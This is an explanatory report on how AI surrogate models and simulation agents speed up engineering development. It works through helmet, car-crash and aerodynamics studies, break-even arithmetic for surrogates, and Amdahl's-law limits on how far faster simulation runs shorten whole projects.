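# Does AI-driven simulation bring technological breakthroughs forward?

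## What is simulation-led development?

In simulation-led product development, engineers test most of their ideas in software and build hardware only for the few that look promising. A carmaker crashes a computer model of a car many times before it crashes a real one. Aircraft designers call the practice simulation-based design, and Raj (2024), in *Effectiveness of CFD for Aircraft Design*, describes its aim as a virtual prototype realistic enough to use in place of a physical one. (CFD is computational fluid dynamics, the calculation of how air and liquids flow.) The practice is decades old, but AI has recently made parts of it much faster, because a neural network can be trained to imitate a simulation and produce results in a fraction of a second instead of minutes or hours. A lot else usually has to happen between the first sketch and the finished product, and whether faster simulation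 brings new technology into use sooner depends on those other steps.

### The design-build-test loop

A bicycle helmet is mostly a foam liner in a thin plastic shell, and US law sets fairly exact requirements for its performance. A laboratory fits the helmet to a dummy head with an accelerometer inside and drops it about two metres onto a flat anvil. The helmet fails if the peak acceleration exceeds 300 g, or 300 times the acceleration due to gravity. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission gives these figures in *Bicycle Helmets*, its guide for businesses.

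The designer works in what engineers call the design-build-test loop. She draws a shape and chooses a foam, a workshop makes a prototype, the laboratory drops it, and she studies the result and changes the drawing. Then they repeat the process. The drop takes an instant, but making the prototype is slow. Motorcycle helmets go through the same loop. They normally take two to three years to develop, with much retooling whenever a part or a foam density turns out wrong, according to Max Strandwitz, chief executive of the Swedish helmet-safety company Mips, in Motorcycle News' *The new Virtual Test Lab by Mips aims to boost lid safety*.

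Simulation can replace many of the middle rounds of prototyping. Mips takes about ten days to build a digital helmet from the manufacturer's drawing. Designers can then try a new vent or a denser foam by editing a file, which before might have required cutting a new mould. A designer can compare twenty liners this way and have the workshop make only two.

For other steps, simulation can only provide information. Software can supply numbers on a helmet's weight and how much it makes a rider sweat, but a person has to decide how much of each riders will accept for a safer helmet. Simulation can also show where the liner of a later prototype is weakest, so testers know where to hit it, but they still have to run the test in a laboratory.

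Stefan Thomke of Harvard Business School studied when designers of integrated circuits should stop simulating and start building prototypes. INFORMS's *Get It Wrong the First Time, Says Harvard Professor* (1998) summarises his answer. A new design is full of errors, and simulation finds them cheaply at first, but each further hour of simulation finds fewer. Designers should switch when a prototype, which costs more but is more accurate, becomes the better way to find the next error. Faster simulation delays the switch but does not remove the need for it, unless the simulation also becomes accurate enough to catch the errors that only prototypes used to reveal.

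Simulation leaves some steps of development unchanged. For certification, CPSC requires at least eight real helmets of every size and model. Before testing them, the laboratory keeps two at room temperature, two at about −15 °C, two at about 50 °C and two under water, each for 4 to 24 hours. The factory still has to make its production moulds and ship the helmets. Simulation also adds work, because the software needs data on how each foam behaves when crushed. One motorcycle helmet can easily contain foam of five densities, and Strandwitz told Motorcycle News that assembling this data is normally what takes the time. Mips hoped then that digital tests would one day replace physical ones, and thought this was a couple of years away, but the eight real helmets are still required.

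### Solvers, surrogates, digital twins and validation

A *solver* is a program that computes physical behaviour by solving the governing equations numerically. For a helmet, the usual method is finite-element analysis, which divides the object into small pieces simple enough to calculate. In *Evaluating child helmet protection and testing standards*, researchers divided one toddler's helmet into about 283,000 pieces. To simulate a crash, the solver calculates how each piece pushes on its neighbours, advances time by a tiny step, and repeats until the impact is over. Using more pieces and shorter steps generally makes the result more accurate but the calculation slower.

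A *surrogate model* is a fast approximation of the solver, now usually a neural network that engineers train on the solver's results. *Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Design Exploration on High Performance Computing Systems* (2026) reports that simulating a high-speed impact on a copper target took the solver about 30 minutes and the surrogate about 10 milliseconds, a factor of 180,000. But the training data came from 1,024 solver runs, which would take about 500 hours if one machine ran them in sequence. A team that needed only a few hundred results would have done better to keep using the solver. Feldkamp, Giabbanelli and David (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Modeling & Simulation*, make the same point in general terms, and add that developing and training a complex surrogate can take more resources than it saves.

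Engineers often use surrogates and full simulation together. In *Surrogate Assisted Pedestrian Protection Design via a Foundation Model Orchestrated Workflow* (2026), a surrogate screens early car shapes for the harm they would do to a pedestrian's leg. Its developers deliberately gave up structural detail so they could train the model, and they check the chosen shapes afterwards with full simulation.

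A *digital twin* is a computer model of one particular physical system, kept up to date with data from that system. For example, an airline might model one jet engine, correct the model after each flight, and use it to decide when to service that engine. The National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) traces the term to NASA planning work around 2010 and treats it as essential that data from the system updates the model and that the model informs decisions about the system. Several experts told the report's committee that the term has no agreed definition, so a company that advertises a digital twin may only mean a detailed simulation.

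*Validation* means checking a simulation's predictions against physical tests. Verification is a separate check that the program solves its equations correctly. A verified program can still make wrong predictions, because its equations may leave out something that matters. *Multi-Objective Optimization Design and Impact Protection Efficacy of Locally Reinforced P-TPMS Forehead* compares a simulated helmet drop with a measured one. The peak acceleration was 212.6 g in the simulation and 232.1 g in the test, an error of about 8.4%. That is accurate enough to rank one liner above another, but not to judge whether a helmet near a legal limit would pass. If the same error held for a bicycle helmet that scored 280 g in simulation, the real helmet would reach about 306 g and fail.

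### Simulation before AI

Finite-element analysis grew out of structural engineering in the 1940s. In the early 1950s Jon Turner of Boeing brought in two professors, Ray Clough and Harold Martin, to help him work out, before an aircraft went into production, whether its wing would survive the stresses of flight. Clough's engineering college at Berkeley had owned a single digital computer, which could solve at most 40 equations at once, but by 1960 Berkeley had installed one about 100 times faster. Clough named the method that year. *Eighty Years of the Finite Element Method* (Liu, Li and Park, 2021) reports that his first paper under the new name left most of the audience unimpressed. By the end of the 1980s the three big US carmakers were running the method on thousands of workstations.

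NASA developed NASTRAN, one of the programs that spread the method, for its own engineers in the 1960s, and industry soon adopted it, according to the agency's *NASTRAN*. Space Foundation's *NASA Structural Analysis Computer Software* reports that Bell Helicopter, an early user, had needed 4,550 working hours to analyse five load conditions on a helicopter. With NASTRAN, it needed 1,675 hours for 36. The work per condition fell about twentyfold, but total hours fell by less than a factor of three because the engineers used much of the gain to make the analysis more thorough, examining seven times as many conditions.

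Computational fluid dynamics followed a little later. Raj dates the first simple codes in aircraft design to the 1960s, and the routine use of codes that model turbulence to the 1990s. The benefit is clearer for airliners than for fighters. Boeing tested more than 50 wing configurations in the wind tunnel for its 767, but expected to need no more than a dozen for the aircraft that became the 787 (Boeing, 2003). One tunnel model took nearly four months to build, so testing fewer wings saves substantial work, though Boeing still planned tunnel tests into 2006. The F-22 fighter took more than 40,000 hours of wind-tunnel testing, and the F-35, about a decade newer, took more than 48,000. Raj attributes this to the codes remaining unreliable where air separates from the surface or rolls up into vortices, conditions in which fighters fly far more than airliners do.

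Thomke and Takahiro Fujimoto of the University of Tokyo ran a broader test in the car industry, extending earlier surveys to cover 72 car projects between 1980 and 1999, when digital design tools improved enormously. Thomke reports in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Capturing the Real Value of Innovation Tools* that by the late 1990s Western firms had the more advanced software and the more detailed crash models, but Japanese firms had widened their lead in development performance. The number of physical prototypes per project did not fall significantly either, as engineers who had spent decades learning from real models built extra ones to check the simulations. The study shows that an industry can buy much better simulation tools without shortening its schedules much. It does not prove that the tools were useless, because the sample stops in 1999 and Thomke allows that tighter safety rules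 may have pushed the number of prototypes up.

Simulation had already become much faster several times before AI was applied to it. AI may speed it up further, and perhaps also help with the slow human work around a simulation, such as writing the code and reading the results.

### Run speed-up, cycle speed-up and date shift

Public claims about simulation tend to run three quantities together.

*Run speed-up* is how many times faster one simulation finishes. GM (2026) reports that an analysis of a crushed car roof now takes under five minutes instead of 8 to 40 hours, a run speed-up of roughly 100 to 500. Berkeley got a run speed-up of about 100 by changing computers in 1959.

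*Cycle speed-up* is how many times shorter the whole development cycle becomes, from the start of a design to its release or first use. A company that says its last helmet took thirty months to develop and its new one took fifteen is claiming a cycle speed-up of two.

*Date shift* is how many years earlier people should expect a technology to arrive. For example, if AI simulation means the first fusion power station will open in 2040 instead of 2050, the date shift is ten years.

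Readers can easily miss the shift from a claim about faster simulation runs to one about faster development. Mips (2023) announced that its virtual laboratory gives results faster than physical tests, and in the same release spoke of "significantly reducing costs and time-to-market for new helmets". The second claim is about the whole development cycle, but the release gives no development times, before or after, to support it. A newspaper could go one step further and turn "simulations of fusion plasma now run a thousand times faster" into "fusion is closer than we thought".

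The run speed-up can be much larger than the cycle speed-up. Suppose a helmet takes thirty months to develop, including about six weeks in which the designers run a hundred ten-hour simulations, one after another. If each run took five minutes instead, all hundred would take about a working day. The run speed-up would be 120, but the project would still take about twenty-eight and a half months, a cycle speed-up of 1.05.

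This leaves out the best argument for simulation, which is that designers will do thousands of runs rather than stop at a hundred. The extra runs may catch a flaw that would otherwise have appeared only in hardware, and so save a whole round of building and testing. For an aircraft wing, that could save the four months it takes to make another tunnel model, which is far longer than the computing time. Faster simulation can therefore save more time than the team used to spend waiting for the computer. How much it saves depends on how many physical rounds the extra runs make unnecessary, which can't be predicted from the waiting time.

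A shorter design cycle also does not translate directly into an earlier breakthrough. If the first fusion power station requires several machines, each designed with the lessons of the one before, the time saved in each cycle adds up. But if it is held up by licensing, funding, or a wall material that nobody has yet made, a shorter design cycle may not change the date at all.

### Breakthroughs and better products

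In this report, a breakthrough is the first working example of a new capability. The Wright brothers' flight of December 1903 was a breakthrough, even though it lasted only 12 seconds and had no practical use. The Boeing 787 is a much better aircraft, but it is not a breakthrough because it improved on an existing product.

Nearly all the evidence so far concerns improved versions, which are the easier case. Boeing could check its codes against decades of tunnel and flight data on airliner wings. The designer of a first-of-its-kind machine has little to check against, and Raj observes that judging the quality of a computed flow is nearly impossible without wind-tunnel data. The problem is worse for surrogates, since Feldkamp and colleagues note that machine-learning models' predictions can quickly get worse outside the range of their training data. However, a first example does not have to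 be cheap, durable or certified for sale, so its developers can skip some of the slow steps that a helmet requires.

The question is how much AI's speedup of simulation shortens individual projects, and how much that in turn speeds up a whole field and brings breakthroughs forward. Forecasters of advanced AI care most about *transformative capabilities*, which are technologies that would greatly change the economy or the pace of further progress, such as cheap fusion power or AI that can do most research. Many expect AI to take over much of the thinking in research and development, but they disagree about what happens next. If good enough simulation can replace most experiments, new energy sources, materials and medicines could follow within a few years of an AI able to design them. If it can't, even a brilliant AI will have to wait for someone to build the reactor or run the clinical trial,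 and forecasters have to add those years to their estimates.

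## How does AI speed up a simulation, and when does it give wrong answers?

AI saves time on simulation in two ways. A surrogate model replaces the solver on most runs, which saves computing time. Agents built on language models help set up the solver and deal with its errors, which saves engineers' time. Both can produce a wrong answer that looks like a right one, so engineers need a way to tell when to go back to the solver or to a physical test.

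### Building a surrogate for a car crash

Engineers at General Motors and the chipmaker NVIDIA built surrogates for a head-on crash (Nabian, Chavare and colleagues, 2025, *Automotive Crash Dynamics Modeling Accelerated with Machine Learning*). They first chose the design parameters, which are the things a designer may change. They kept the shape of a car's bare metal body fixed and let the thickness of 33 parts at the front vary by up to 20% either way. A designer might want to know whether thinner metal at the front would save weight without letting the footwell crumple.

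Next they picked 150 combinations of thicknesses and used LS-DYNA, a commercial crash solver, to simulate a body with each combination hitting a rigid wall at 56 km/h. The simulated body had about 400,000 mesh points. Each run took about ten minutes on GM's computing cluster, while a complete car can take more than 15 hours. They trained the network on 90% of the results, about 135 crashes, used 5% to monitor the training, and held back the last 5% as a test.

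The network receives the undamaged body and the thickness of each part, and predicts the acceleration of every point. A short calculation turns these accelerations into the points' positions a moment later. The network then repeats the process from those positions until the crash is over. During training, a program compares the predicted positions with the solver's and adjusts the network's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to reduce the difference. The team went through the training data 8,000 times.

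When a network predicts a crash step by step, small errors compound. If it trains only on single steps, each starting from the solver's exact positions, it doesn't learn to correct its own errors. Nabian and colleagues got lower errors by running the network through the whole crash on its own output during training.

A prediction for a new design then takes seconds on one workstation. On the held-back designs, the better of their two types of network predicted the footwell's movement closely, but its predictions of velocity, and especially acceleration, were poor. This is a serious gap, because acceleration is one of the main indicators of injury. The team suspects the cause is that the training penalised only errors in position. A small wobble in the predicted position adds little to that penalty, but it can cause a large error in acceleration, which depends on how sharply the position curve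 bends. The network also can't represent metal tearing, and the test covered only seven or eight designs, all with the same body shape.

### Graph networks, transformers and neural operators

The networks in use differ mainly in how they pass information from one part of the object to another. In a car crash, for example, an impact at the bumper affects the footwell through the metal in between, and the network has to account for that.

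A *graph network* treats each mesh point as a node with links to its neighbours. In each round, every node updates its numbers using those of its neighbours. Nabian and colleagues used 15 rounds, so information could travel at most 15 links, which is not far on a fine mesh. So they also tried a coarser graph, with about a tenth of the points and some extra long-distance links. One pass through the training data then took 16 seconds instead of 110, and the error in position was about the same.

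A *transformer*, the type of network behind language models, normally compares every point with every other. On a mesh of 85,000 points, that would take about seven billion comparisons in each layer. Transolver, a transformer made for meshes, avoids most of them by grouping points that behave alike, such as those in crumpling metal or in metal moving as one rigid block. It then compares the groups and passes the results back to the points. The crash study used 128 groups, and Transolver was somewhat more accurate than the graph network.

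A *neural operator* is designed to learn the relation between whole fields, such as the shape of a body and the pressure over its surface. It is not tied to one mesh, so in principle engineers can train it at one resolution and use it at another. The best-known version, the Fourier neural operator, breaks a field into waves of different lengths, adjusts the strength of each wave and adds them up again. This works better on a regular grid than on an irregular shape such as the surface of a car.

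*CarBench* (Elrefaie, Shu and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven models on the air pressure over 1,154 simulated cars that the models had not seen. Each model's score is the size of its error against the solver divided by the size of the solver's pressure field, so 0 is perfect and predicting zero everywhere would score 1. A Fourier neural operator, which had to fit each car onto a grid of 32 × 32 × 32 cells, scored 0.30. A graph network scored 0.20 and took 232 milliseconds per car. Transolver, a transformer, scored 0.15 and took 30 milliseconds. The best model, also a transformer, scored 0.14.

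*Physics-informed training* can be combined with any of these. The training program penalizes the output for differing from the solver's results and also for how badly it breaks the governing equations, for example by letting air vanish between one point and the next. The equations supply some of the information that would otherwise have to come from solver runs, so engineers may need fewer runs, which is why Nabian and colleagues suggest it as a next step. It can't help with anything the equations leave out.

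### When does a surrogate pay for itself?

*No Free Lunch in Flow Surrogates under Time-Varying Boundary Conditions* (2026) gives a simple rule for the break-even point, the number of designs a surrogate must evaluate before it has saved as much computing time as it cost. The rule holds when a prediction takes almost no time compared with a solver run:

break-even number of designs ≈ training runs + (training time ÷ time per solver run)

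The crash study gives enough figures to calculate the break-even point. The team ran the solver 150 times, at ten minutes per run. Training on the full mesh took 8,000 passes of 110 seconds each, or about 244 hours, in which the solver could have done another 1,467 runs. The surrogate therefore breaks even at about 1,620 designs. The other two rows below show the same calculation for the coarser graph and for a complete car that takes the solver 15 hours.

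| Case | Time per solver run | Training time | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car body, full mesh | 10 minutes | 244 hours | about 1,620 designs |
| Car body, coarser graph | 10 minutes | 36 hours | about 360 designs |
| Complete car, if training took no longer | 15 hours | 244 hours | about 170 designs |

This calculation is rough, because a complete car would probably take longer to train on, and an hour on the eight NVIDIA chips used for training does not cost the same as an hour on GM's cluster. But it shows that surrogates break even soonest when the solver is slow, and that faster predictions could not bring the break-even point below 150, the number of solver runs the team had already made.

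*Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (2026) describes an earlier study in which a surrogate made each run far faster but the whole job only about 1.5 times as fast. The study needed 30,000 evaluations, which would have taken the solver over 18 hours. Preparing the surrogate took about 12 hours, and its predictions took almost no time. *Efficient Neural Surrogates for Linear Radiation Transport on the Lattice and Hohlraum* (2026) measured the break-even point on two problems about how radiation passes through materials and found that it was between 781 and roughly 1,050 evaluations.

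Even these sums may flatter the surrogate, because they compare it with a solver running at full accuracy. A surrogate is usually less accurate than that, and an engineer who can live with the error could also run the solver on a coarser mesh, which is much cheaper. Zhang, Marwah and colleagues (2026), in *Breakeven complexity*, therefore compare the surrogate with the cheapest solver setting that has the same error:

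break-even number = up-front cost ÷ (cost of a solver run at equal error − cost of a prediction)

If the coarse solver run takes no more compute than the surrogate's prediction, the surrogate never saves enough compute to make up for what was used to build it. Zhang and colleagues found that surrogates for some fairly simple two-dimensional problems had to be called hundreds of thousands of times to reach that point. But the number of calls fell consistently as the researchers made the problems harder, by adding a dimension, simulating a longer period or making the flow more turbulent. This is encouraging for industrial users, whose problems are mostly of the harder kind.

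Training a surrogate can be worthwhile even if it increases total computing, because people wait less for results. In *Surrogate Assisted Pedestrian Protection Design via a Foundation Model Orchestrated Workflow*, Honda engineers made 1,800 solver runs to train a surrogate, which then tested 500 candidates in each search for a safer bumper. Testing those candidates with the solver would take 500 runs per search, so the surrogate reduces the total number of solver runs only from the fourth search onward. But the training runs were finished before the designers began, and a search that would have taken weeks now takes them seconds.

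### Designs unlike the training data

Nabian and colleagues tested their surrogates on new thicknesses of the same parts and left radically different shapes for later work. Two studies of car aerodynamics have measured how surrogates perform when the shape changes.

Elrefaie and colleagues tested Transolver on car body types they had left out of its training. When they trained it on fastbacks (cars whose roof slopes down to the tail) and estates, and tested it on notchbacks (cars with a separate boot), the error was 0.17, hardly worse than the 0.15 after training on every type. When they left out the fastbacks and tested it on those, the error was 0.49. Some of the difference may come from the amount of data, because leaving out the fastbacks cut the training set by more than half.

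*Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics* (Nerrise, Busch and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test of five surrogates trained on 436 simulations of one notchback design and its variants. On similar cars, their errors ranged from 0.04 to 0.28. On four other collections, which included SUVs and simplified car-like blocks, the errors ranged from 0.58 to 2.04 without retraining. In nine of the twenty combinations of surrogate and collection, the surrogate did worse than a model that predicted zero pressure everywhere.

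The change of shape can't be the only reason. By the study's measure, a typical SUV differed from the nearest training car by about 2.2% of its length, compared with about 1.8% for the held-back notchbacks. But the SUV simulations also used a different solver, a quarter-scale model and a higher wind speed. A surrogate learns its solver's biases along with the physics, so a company that changes its solver may have to retrain the surrogate even if its cars stay much the same.

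A few new solver runs can remove most of a surrogate's error on a new type of car. One surrogate's error on SUVs fell from 0.85 to 0.08 after the researchers retrained it on just ten SUV simulations. However, a new network trained from scratch on the same ten did slightly better, at 0.07, so the earlier training had not helped. Ten runs were probably enough only because the SUVs were all variants of a single design. Retraining also raised the surrogate's error on the original notchbacks from 0.04 to 0.24, though the researchers reduced this to 0.06 by including some of the old simulations in the retraining.

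### Two kinds of error

The scores in both car studies compare a surrogate with a solver, and a solver can be wrong too. The total error of a prediction has two parts:

surrogate − reality = (surrogate − solver) + (solver − reality)

Suppose a solver gives a car a drag coefficient of 0.25, and the wind tunnel gives 0.27. A surrogate trained on a hundred solver runs might predict 0.24. With a million runs it would predict almost exactly 0.25, which is still 0.02 too low, because more solver data only brings the surrogate closer to the solver. The surrogate's error can also partly cancel the solver's. A rough surrogate that happened to predict 0.26 would be closer to the tunnel result than one that matched the solver exactly, and a team that had only the tunnel result for comparison might wrongly conclude that the rough surrogate was a good model.

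Honda's surrogate has both kinds of error. It predicts thirteen measures of injury to a pedestrian's leg from ten design parameters, seven for the shape of the car's front and three for how hard it pushes back. On held-back designs its average R² was 0.87, so it accounted for about 87% of the variation between designs. The engineers used *conformal prediction* to give each prediction a margin of error. They set some designs aside, recorded how far the surrogate missed on each, and chose a margin wide enough to cover 95% of the misses. The margin was about 3 mm either way for knee-ligament stretch and about 45 newton-metres for the bending force at one point on the shin.

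The method doesn't require the errors to follow any particular pattern, but it assumes that new designs resemble the ones set aside. The margins also cover only the difference between the surrogate's predictions and its solver's results. The training simulations modeled the leg in detail but simplified the front of the car to springs and masses. If a real bumper has a bracket behind it that stops it from giving way, the injury could be far outside the margin, and another 10,000 runs of the same simulation would not reveal it.

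A more detailed simulation may narrow the second gap, but only physical tests can show how wide it is, as the drop test did for the simulated helmet. Some teams also train their models on physical measurements. *A Blueprint for Self-Evolving Coding Agents in Vehicle Aerodynamic Drag Prediction* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes training on many quick airflow simulations, fewer detailed ones and a few wind-tunnel results. The wind-tunnel results are meant to correct the model where the quick simulations are least reliable. Robots trained in simulation face the same gap, as do fusion researchers, whose surrogates reproduce the errors in their plasma codes.

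### Screening with the surrogate and checking with the solver

Because surrogates are fast but sometimes wrong, engineers mostly use them to decide which designs deserve a solver run. Ren and colleagues, at Baidu and the car-design firm IAT, call this "screen-and-escalate". An engineer generates a large batch of shapes, and the surrogate predicts the drag of each and how uncertain the prediction is. The engineer then runs the solver on designs with uncertain predictions, designs outside the surrogate's training range, and a few of the top-ranked designs. The solver's results are added to the training data, which improves the surrogate's predictions for the kinds of shapes the designers are working on.

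The top-ranked designs need checking even when the surrogate's estimated uncertainty is low. If its errors are partly random, some designs will rank near the top only because it has underestimated their drag, and a larger batch is likely to put more of these designs there. Honda's search has a similar problem. It kept 35 of its 500 candidates because their predicted injuries were below the limits, but a design predicted to pass by 10 newton-metres, with a margin of error of 45, could easily fail. The engineers use these margins of error to pick out such cases for a detailed simulation.

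For screening, a surrogate's ranking of designs matters more than the accuracy of each value. The best surrogates in Ren and colleagues' tests correctly predicted which of two cars had less drag about 92% of the time. Their average error in the drag coefficient was 0.028, around a tenth of a typical modern car's coefficient. That accuracy is good enough to discard the worst half of a batch, but not to promise a buyer a certain driving range. Ren and colleagues would trust a surrogate for adjusting the angle of a spoiler, but would use it only for a first sift if the whole underbody were new. They expect the method to cut the time needed to shortlist designs from weeks to hours, but they give no before-and-after times from a real vehicle programme.

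Another approach keeps the solver in every run. Many solvers start from a guess and improve it step by step until the answer stops changing. In *NOWS* (2025), a neural operator supplies the first guess and the solver improves it from there. This removes nearly all of the first kind of error, because the solver still works to its usual accuracy, but running the solver limits how much time the approach can save.

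### Agents that set up and run simulations

Much of the delay in a simulation comes before the solver starts. Ren and colleagues estimate that one detailed airflow simulation typically needs 2 to 8 hours to repair the geometry, 4 to 24 hours to make the mesh, and then 6 to 36 hours in the queue for a computer. A surrogate that needs a clean mesh as input avoids only part of this delay.

Agents can now do some of the preparation. An agent is a language model that can write files, run programs, read the results and try again. An engineer describes the problem in words, and the agent writes the solver's input files and starts the run. If the run crashes, the agent reads the error log, changes the files and restarts the run. *CAX-Agent* (2026) tested this repair step on 50 structural problems and found that a language model using the error log recovered many more failed runs than a fixed set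 of repair rules did.

Agents rarely fail to finish easy simulations. In *PDE-Agents* (2026), 97.8% of 1,369 runs eventually succeeded, but the average run took only about 2.5 seconds of solver time, and more than half of the runs came from an automatic sweep through similar cases. Agents finish fewer of the harder problems. *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result* (2026) reports that a system called Foam-Agent completed 88.2% of 110 basic airflow cases and 62.5% of 16 advanced ones. Language models have improved quickly, so current agents may well finish more of the advanced cases.

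A simulation can finish running and still give a wrong answer. *A Preliminary Assessment of Coding Agents for CFD Workflows* (2026) found that agents could handle simple two-dimensional flows, but had more trouble with errors that produce no error message, such as a mesh that fails to include an obstacle properly. The solver then calculates a believable flow for the wrong object. If an engineer adds that run to a training set, the surrogate will reproduce the mistake. *MarkovSim* (2026) therefore counts a run as a success only if the answer is within 10% of a known value, and repeats each problem three times because an agent that solves it once may fail the next time. This check works for benchmark problems but not for a new design, which has no known value to compare with, so an engineer has to inspect the set-up or run a physical test.

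Agents can also build the surrogates. In Ren and colleagues' system, a language model writes a complete training program, runs it, checks the resulting surrogate's score, and then modifies the better programs, for 500 rounds. In one run, the first programs crashed. The score first jumped when the agent changed the goal from predicting each car's drag to predicting which of two cars had less. The results depended heavily on the choice of language model. The best one produced surrogates that ranked 92% of pairs correctly, while the weakest reached 55%, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

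Honda's agent has the simpler job of passing a designer's limits to the search program. The designer types that the hood may move by 20 mm and the grille by 50 mm, and a 2024 language model passes those limits on. Siemens engineers also want agents to help when a search fails. *Automotive Engineering-Centric Agentic AI Workflow Framework* (Son, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a suspension search that finds no workable design because two requirements conflict. The agent would check which limits the failed designs broke, find similar cases from past projects and suggest which limit to relax. An engineer would then accept or reject the suggestion. This is a proposal, and Siemens has not yet measured how much time it would save.

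## How much of a project's calendar can faster simulation save?

Faster simulation brings a project's finish date forward only if the project was waiting for the simulation. Some steps have to wait for earlier ones, while others can happen at the same time. A carmaker can't order the steel dies that stamp the body panels until its engineers have settled the shape of the body, but it can plan the advertising in the meantime. The longest chain of dependent steps, called the *critical path*, sets the earliest date the project can finish. If the simulation is on this path, making it a day shorter can bring the finish forward by up to a day.

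### Amdahl's law for a project

In 1967 the computer scientist Gene Amdahl argued that speeding up one part of a computation can save no more than the time the computer spends on that part. Klein (2011), in *Amdahl's Law*, states the rule for processes in general, and it applies to projects too.

Let T be the length of the critical path and f the share of it that is simulation. Simulation then takes fT, and everything else takes (1 − f)T. If simulation becomes k times faster, it takes fT/k, while everything else takes as long as before. Dividing the old total by the new one gives

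cycle speed-up = T ÷ ((1 − f)T + fT/k) = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/k)

In an example with invented figures, a new car takes 48 months from first concept to first sale, and 12 of those months are simulation on the critical path, so f is 0.25. A surrogate cuts each crash run from 15 hours to one minute, so the run speed-up, k, is 900. The 12 months of simulation shrink to about ten hours, but the whole programme still takes about 36 months, a cycle speed-up of 1.33.

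*Crash Assessment via Mesh-Based Graph Neural Networks and Physics-Aware Attention* (2026) gives a run speed-up of up to 20,000 for a complete car, but its surrogate predicts a much smaller model, for which the like-for-like figure is about 350. The programme would take 36 months with either speed-up, and about 37 months with a speed-up of only ten. If simulation fills a fraction f of the critical path, the cycle speed-up approaches a ceiling of 1/(1 − f) as runs get faster. Halving a programme through faster runs alone would therefore require simulation to fill at least half of the critical path.

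A real team wouldn't get the full 900-fold speedup, because it still has to check the surrogate's best designs with the solver, as in *Generative AI-Driven Parametric Design Optimization Framework for Vehicle Closure Systems* (2026), a study of parts such as car hoods. Twelve months of back-to-back 15-hour runs is 584 runs. If the engineers still use the solver for 30 of them, the simulation stage takes about 19 days and is only about 19 times faster than before. The solver runs add less than three weeks to the 36 months.

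Training the surrogate could take longer than the checks. Nabian and colleagues ran 150 simulations to train theirs, which would take 94 days if run one after another at 15 hours each. A company that started them when the simulation stage began would lose about three of the twelve months it hoped to save. It can avoid this by running many simulations at once, or by training on data from earlier cars if the new one is similar enough.

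### Dropping a round of prototypes

The formula assumes that the project goes through the same steps as before. If simulation makes a step unnecessary, it can save more time than the formula predicts.

Suppose the remaining 36 months include several six-month rounds of building and testing prototypes and correcting the design. If engineers using simulation find the faults that one round would have found, managers can drop that round. The programme then takes 30 months, and the cycle speed-up rises from 1.33 to 1.6. BMW developed its 6 Series Gran Coupé without the usual stage of making prototype parts with temporary tools, according to Dassault Systèmes (2020), which sells simulation software.

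Often nobody knows in advance how many rounds a design will need. If each round has a probability p of exposing a fault that forces another round, the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − p). If p is one half, the company can expect two rounds, or 12 months. If better simulation beforehand lowers p to one quarter, it can expect 1.33 rounds, or eight months. In *DART system analysis*, Hardwick, Clay and colleagues studied the work of simulation analysts at Sandia National Laboratories in the US. They found that lowering the chance of having to return to an earlier step could save as much as making the steps faster. Reducing how much of a step the analysts had to redo on each return could save 40% to 80% as much. Their figures cover only the analysis work, but the same logic applies to rounds of hardware.

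Dropping a round is also risky. If the simulation has missed a fault, the company may not discover it until after it has paid for production tools, when a correction takes longer. Suppose a correction at that stage takes ten months. Dropping the six-month round then saves four months on average if it adds a 20% chance of needing such a correction, and loses time if it adds more than 60%. Managers therefore need to know how well the simulation has predicted past physical tests, and a faster surrogate doesn't improve that record.

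### Front-loading

The delay a fault causes depends heavily on when someone finds it. If a pipe runs through a bracket in the design, a designer can move the pipe on screen in minutes. Once the toolmaker has cut the dies for the bracket, fixing the same fault may require new dies. If those take four months to make, finding the fault before the first dies are cut saves four months.

Thomke and Fujimoto (2000), in *The effect of “front-loading” problem-solving on product development performance*, use *front-loading* to mean deliberately finding and solving problems at earlier stages. One of their examples is the digital mock-up, a computer model of the whole assembled product, which Boeing and Chrysler used to find parts that got in each other's way. Companies had sometimes found such clashes only during or after the first full-scale assembly. Hardwick and colleagues add that a problem found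 late takes more work to fix because going back from a late step makes people repeat the smaller loops of correction in between. Late discoveries are also common. Laura Black quotes a programme manager at a company she studied: "We don't know what we don't know until it's real late."

Thomke and Fujimoto discuss two ways to front-load. A company can carry knowledge from one project to the next, for example by writing a "postmortem" of each project's problems so that the next team looks for them at the start. This needs no simulation. A company can also solve problems faster by using simulation for quick rounds of trial and correction and keeping physical prototypes for the later stages, where accuracy matters more. A surrogate trained on past projects does some of both. Jacomo Corbo, chief executive of PhysicsX, which sells such models, says in AutoTechInsight's *How AI is shaping the future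 of mobility* that engineers often archive or throw away simulation results once they have made the decision at hand. A surrogate can apply those results to the next car when the designers have only a rough shape.

The evidence that front-loading shortens projects comes mainly from Japanese carmakers. In a field study at Toyota, Thomke and Fujimoto found that a systematic effort had moved problem-finding and problem-solving to earlier stages. *Shortening Lead Time through Early Problem Solving* (Fujimoto, 1997) reports that some Japanese carmakers cut their engineering lead time from about 30 months to 20 or less in the mid-1990s, and names front-loading as a key method. That would be a speed-up of at least 1.5 for the engineering stage, more than faster runs alone could achieve in the 48-month example. But case studies like these can't separate the effect of front-loading from that of the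 companies' other changes, and front-loading depends only partly on simulation.

Using simulation early may have mattered more than having good software. Thomke's article in MIT Sloan Management Review reports that some Japanese firms ran their first crash simulations only months after they began laying out the vehicle, while firms elsewhere started months later with more detailed models. Thomke thinks the early models were probably far from perfect, but building them forced engineers to talk to each other and solve problems sooner. The firms that simulated early also had physical prototypes early, so we can't give simulation all the credit.

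Early simulation also lets departments work in parallel. In the late 1990s BMW wanted to test virtual cars while design was still going on, and Thomke stresses that it had to reorganise how its groups worked together to do so. In the invented programme, suppose the interior designers used to wait eight months for a finished body. If they can start after five months, using a provisional computer model, the programme shortens by another three months, from 30 to 27. They may lose some of that time if the body changes after they start and they have to redo their work.

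### Spending the time on more designs

Corbo says a company with a fast surrogate can either launch sooner or use the saved time to try many more designs and still finish on the original date. The most complex simulations take several days, he says, so for many systems the development plan allows only two rounds of simulation before the project has to move on. As a result, engineers send many parts to manufacturing with designs far from the best possible.

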